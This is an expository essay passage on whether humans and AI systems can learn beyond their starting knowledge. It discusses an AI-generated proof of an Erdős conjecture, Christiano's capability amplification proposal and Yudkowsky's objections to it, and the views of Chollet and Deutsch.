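Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether language models only repeat their sources, because no source contains the answer. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi published in 1966. It concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The conjecture is that if all the numbers *a* in a primitive set are large enough, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the set can't be much more than 1.

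The proof relies on the von Mangoldt function, written Λ, which mathematicians have used since the nineteenth century. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and otherwise zero. If you add up Λ for all the divisors of a number, you get the logarithm of the number. The divisors of 12 that count are 2, 4 and 3, and

log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

Dividing each term by log 12 gives three fractions that add up to 1, so they can be used as the probabilities of moving at random from one number to another. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that specialists had approached such problems differently since 1935 and overlooked this method. He, Terence Tao and others then checked and rewrote the proof, and used the method to solve several related problems.

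The proof is a clear counterexample to the claim that a language model can only repeat what its human sources already knew. Even if the model only combined known ideas, as most mathematicians do, no mathematician had found this combination. The proof doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because nobody has shown how often the base model would have found the same proof.

OpenAI followed this in October 2026 with 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to look at them. Even when a computer accepts a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

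These models were trained on more mathematics than any person could read in a lifetime, so they started with advanced knowledge. Their proofs are weak evidence on whether a learner could get that far from elementary knowledge alone. A program that started with counting, a proof checker and no library would be more like the herders.

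## What does the human example show about other learners?

Human history shows only that learners with humanity's advantages can work their way up from very little. A program that began with counting and a proof checker would have no library, like the first people who counted, but it might lack those advantages. Similarly, the fact that farmers turned teosinte into maize doesn't mean that one gardener could do it in a year. Before applying the human example to another learner, we need to know which advantages mattered and whether that learner has them or something that does the same job.

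### Which advantages did humanity need?

People had evolved brains, billions of lives, thousands of generations, a physical world to test ideas against, language and later writing, and rival groups. If some learner has achieved something without one of these, that condition wasn't necessary for the achievement.

People clearly needed a capable brain to go beyond their starting knowledge. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Over nine months she learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases, but she never spoke. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Henrich's work, claims that an individual human is hardly more intelligent than an individual chimpanzee, and that people pulled ahead because evolution made them constant imitators. Even if that is right, the urge to imitate is inborn. But a learner's abilities don't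 have to come from evolution, as AlphaGo Zero shows.

The billions of human lives helped people go beyond their starting knowledge, but most of them probably weren't necessary. More than 100 billion people have been born, but only a few million were alive when farming began. Large numbers also help less when people can't combine their thinking efficiently. For example, Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, though they discussed their moves online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites this game in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

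Humanity has had roughly 12,000 generations, partly because people die and every child has to start learning from the beginning. A program can copy what an earlier program learned, and a learner that keeps its memory doesn't need generations to preserve knowledge. Newcomers may still be useful, since pairs of homing pigeons found better routes when researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one.

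Learning about the physical world required contact with it, but learning Go or most of pure mathematics did not. *Limits to Learning* mentions Arctic explorers who starved because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. They could not have worked out where seals come up to breathe just by thinking harder on board ship.

People also needed some way to pass on what they learned. Demonstration may have been enough for the first stone tools, but probably not for mathematics. Writing came too late to be necessary for farming or metalworking, and the Incas ran an empire with knotted cords instead. But nobody has developed advanced mathematics without some kind of notation, and a poor notation can hold people back. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before they adopted a better system from the Arabic-speaking world.

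There is least evidence that people needed rival groups, and rivalry seems helpful at most. A group with better boats may displace its neighbours or lead them to copy it, but rivals also destroy knowledge, for example by burning each other's libraries. In the experiment with simulated chemistry, the separate pairs did well because they made different discoveries, and they didn't have to compete. Poncelet had no rivals when he worked in his Russian prison.

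### Combining copies of a limited reasoner

Long lives are harder to classify, because nobody has tried to build up science without them. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *capability amplification*, which depends on whether science can be built up that way. The proposal is to turn a weak decision-maker into a stronger one by combining many copies of it and giving it more computation. He hoped to build powerful AI systems that would keep the good intentions of weaker ones.

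In his example, a question-answering system A doesn't know whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. Someone can still use A to find out:

1. They ask A how to measure solubility. A answers that you see how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water.
2. They ask how much salt dissolves in a litre. A answers 360 grams.
3. They ask how much sugar dissolves in a litre. A answers two kilograms.
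4. They divide 2,000 by 360 and conclude that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

The combination, which Christiano calls A⁺, can answer a question that A couldn't. In more elaborate versions, one copy of A divides a question into parts and gives them to other copies, which can divide them again. All the copies can use a shared memory. This is slow, so the developers train a new model to give A⁺'s answers directly. They then combine copies of the new model and repeat the process. Each new model learns from a teacher that can answer questions the new model can't yet answer, but the teacher consists of copies of the previous model.

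Christiano calls a system *reachable* if some series of these rounds leads to one at least as good. An *obstruction* is a dividing line that amplification can't cross in any number of rounds. His clearest example is a person whose brain contains a random yes-or-no answer for every possible string of 0s and 1s. The only way to get an answer is to read him the string at one digit per second. If the process has to finish within a day, or 86,400 seconds, he can't hear all of a 100,000-digit string. Extra copies of him don't help, because each one would have to hear the whole string, and his answers to long strings can't be worked out from his answers to short ones. The process therefore can't extract the answers to such long strings, even though they are part of his starting knowledge.

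Another possible obstacle is a concept that no copy has time to understand. Christiano imagines people who have never encountered calculus trying to write a good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. None of them could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who together produced correct sentences. He admits that this sounds hard.

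### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky's main example is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He imagines workers who know only arithmetic in the morning, understand algebra by evening, and are then replaced. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent the method, unless they were following instructions for running a much smarter program that none of them understood. He even doubts that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

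If the workers did run such a program, the group would still have invented something no member could. But if an outsider wrote the instructions, the workers would have had a teacher. The workers' good intentions also couldn't guide work they didn't understand. Christiano agrees that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He thinks the disagreement over whether the workers could succeed is really about how far people can divide thinking into small tasks, and he wants to settle it by experiment. In the discussion below the article, one participant predicted good demonstrations within a year or two, but admitted two years later that progress had been much slower than hoped. The slow progress makes it less likely that difficult thinking is easy to divide, though two years is too short to show that it can't be done.

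Yudkowsky also asks where the copies would come from. Nobody can duplicate a person, so developers would have to train a machine to imitate one. He argues that imitating something exactly is generally harder than outperforming it, since people are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and says his approach doesn't depend on it. Even a rough imitation of an educated adult would start with far more than elementary knowledge, so its success would be weak evidence about a learner that started with counting.

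Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about AlphaGo Zero. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) treats it as a working example of his idea. The network's first guess at a move is the weak reasoner, the search amplifies it, and retraining teaches the network to reach the search's choice directly. Yudkowsky replies that Go has an outside standard, because the rules determine who won. He imagines a different Go network that chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer, but has nothing to score its play. Developers could train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it for another 200, and repeat. He argues that this would only speed up the path to whatever the first network would have settled on, good or bad.

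Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting the original person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

Yudkowsky seems right that Go is an unusually easy case. Copies working on a mathematical proof can use a proof checker, but for a question about virtue they have only their own judgment. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the hope of combining agents that are right 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. This works if their mistakes are independent, as they were in the herder's recounts. But copies of one reasoner tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating the question may not help.

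### An hour each or a lifetime each

Suppose each person in a line has one hour to read the previous person's notes, do some work and write new notes. If reading takes 25 minutes and writing takes 10, 25 minutes are left for new work. As the notes get longer, that time shrinks, and when reading takes 50 minutes nobody can add anything, however many people join the line. By contrast, someone with a 40-year career can spend 10 years studying and still have 30 for research.

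People with an hour each could get round this only if nobody had to read everything. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided up the calculation of enormous tables of logarithms in this way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group turned them into instructions, and between sixty and eighty others, most of whom could only add and subtract, did the sums. This worked because the differences between the values of many formulas follow a simple pattern. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences go up by 2 each time. The next difference is 7 + 2 = 9, so the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. A person who can't multiply can continue this list for an hour and then hand it to someone else.

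These workers carried out a plan made by mathematicians with years of training. Their success doesn't show that people with an hour each could have come up with the plan, which the textbook on relativity would require. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Challenges* found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could replace one scientist with a year. The same participant doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, even though they would have about 10,000 times as much time in total. A week is long enough to read a summary and add something. Another participant suggested dividing the knowledge itself, so that if a theory has to meet two conditions, a different person keeps track of each. Zhu compares such a group to an ant colony with a shared memory, but says he is still confused about the details.

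Zhu also argues that someone of fairly ordinary ability could eventually prove Fermat's last theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180, who knew only arithmetic, could prove it in 2,000 years. He then supposes that a person with an IQ of 160 could do in 100 years what the first person does in one, and repeats this step for IQs of 140 and 120. The last person would need

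2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

That is more than 6,000 times as long as our species has existed. But the eight billion people alive today together live two billion years every three months, so dividing the work may be a bigger problem than the total time. The weakest part of the argument is the factor of 100, which is a guess. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks chimpanzees fall below a threshold for this kind of reasoning, so for a chimpanzee the factor would be infinite. Multiplying guesses can't rule out such a threshold between 120 and 180. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't help anyone who needs the proof within ten years.

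### Learning more from Brahe than Brahe knew

A machine that learns by imitating people may not inherit their limits. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* illustrates this with an imaginary program trained on texts written up to 1601. The program has to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe writes in his journal. About every 26 months, Mars appears to stop, move backwards across the sky for a couple of months, and then go forwards again. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the program helped to predict these reversals, even though Brahe never discovered the laws behind them. The positions he recorded, like the laboratory results in the medical reports, didn't depend on the writer's theories.

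Johannes Kepler learned more from Brahe's records than Brahe had. His best theory with a circular orbit for Mars disagreed with some of the observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler trusted Brahe's measurements to be more accurate than that, so he gave up the circle and eventually found that the orbit is an ellipse. He also had Copernicus's theory and had worked with Brahe, so the records weren't his only source.

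One objection to the example is that a program can predict well without finding the underlying law. Astronomers predicted Mars's reversals for centuries by combining circles, and *If Anyone Builds It* itself mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A program might learn patterns that work for Mars but not for comets. This is a good objection to the claim that prediction guarantees understanding, but the example depends only on the weaker claim that a learner can find a law its source didn't know, as Kepler did.

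Another objection is that the program learns to imitate what Brahe wrote, including his mistakes. He thought the Sun was about twenty times closer than it is, which made some of his corrections wrong, and a perfect imitator would reproduce them. It might contain a better model of the sky, but someone would still have to extract it. Mistakes that vary from person to person are less of a problem. Maia, a chess program, learns to predict the moves of players at a chosen level. Its weakest version plays better than the people it learned from, probably because it picks their most common move, which avoids many of their individual blunders.

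The records limit what a learner can discover from them, but the learner can still go beyond what their authors understood. Brahe had no telescope, so studying his journals could not have revealed the moons of Jupiter, which Galileo saw in 1610.

### Could one system repeat what civilisation did?

In a 2017 essay that MIRI quotes at length, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, wrote that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". In his view, a clever person raised in the jungle is only a hairless ape. He argued that no individual can build a machine more intelligent than a person, though billions of people accumulating knowledge over thousands of years may do it. He concluded that a superhuman AI working alone would be no more able than a single person to design something greater than itself.

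Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a more general problem-solving ability that can rely on tools and other technology. The distinction explains how people can solve far more problems than their ancestors did without having much better brains.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method does better than chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and objected to drawing conclusions about AI from it. Yudkowsky explains why with coins. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row give no reason to expect another. But most real sequences have patterns, and simple rules can exploit them. One such rule, which is due to Laplace, gives the chance of heads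 after *M* heads and *N* tails as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss will be heads. The rule does badly in a world without patterns, but so would every other learner, including the herder who expects seven goats and five goats to make twelve again. So the theorem can't show that a machine will fail where people succeeded.

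Yudkowsky replies to the argument about civilisation that humanity "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since no aliens taught us. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went beyond what humans had learned about Go over centuries, so a single system can get further than civilisation in at least one thing. He asks why designing AI should be different.

*Limits to Learning* answers by applying Rogers's point about language to the physical world, most of which doesn't supply unlimited data as Go does. Rocket engineers, for example, had to build rockets that failed. In the essay's hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200 and all the research papers from the next fifty years, many scientists would surely take the papers. Yudkowsky grants that any learner needs some experience but points out that this doesn't mean it needs a lot.

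How much experience a learner needs probably varies by subject, and it makes a large difference to speed. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers. If a share *s* of the work consists of waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1000).

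If waiting takes up 2% of the time, work goes about 48 times faster, which is close to his guess. If it takes up 20%, work goes about five times faster, and at 50% only twice as fast. Mathematicians with a proof checker may be near the 2% case. Doctors who must wait five years to see whether patients survive would speed up much less.

Chollet's conclusion also depends on what counts as one system. He is right that no isolated person could repeat the history of science. But a system that runs many copies of itself, shares their results, keeps everything it learns and can do experiments is more like a civilisation than a person. Yudkowsky says it makes little difference whether we call such a system one agent or a hundred. If it has what made civilisation productive, Chollet's argument gives no reason it couldn't repeat civilisation's progress, though it may still need a long time and many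 experiments.

### Is there anything people couldn't explain?

The physicist David Deutsch agrees with Yudkowsky that machines could do everything people do, but denies that any mind could understand things that people can't. In an interview, Naval's *David Deutsch*, he says that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than the human one, and that assuming otherwise amounts to invoking the supernatural. Part of his reasoning, as The Deep Dish's *Book Review* summarises it, is that people can carry out any computation given enough time and paper. He also holds that a learner either has the ability to create explanations or lacks it. On this view, a learner that has it faces no limit on what it can explain. Deutsch and Siskin add in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* that a machine with general intelligence would be a person.

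Being able to carry out any computation isn't enough for understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a child in kindergarten could learn the basic operations of logic, and so do any calculation step by step, with no idea why. De Prony's workers were in a similar position. Deutsch therefore needs his claim about explanation as well as his claim about computation, and the one about explanation is much harder to test. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the 21–24% of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey. Patel asked whether those who can't add up a bank deposit slip could really have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Their scores show what they could do at the time, which is weak evidence about what they could learn with good teaching and much longer to study. But nobody has shown that they could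 learn enough to come up with that theory.

Yudkowsky thinks a mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. He points out that people in 1517 wouldn't have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. This example fits Deutsch's view at least as well, because a teacher could have explained the physics to someone from 1517 in a few lessons. Without such a teacher, people took more than three hundred years to build a machine that cools by compressing a vapour.
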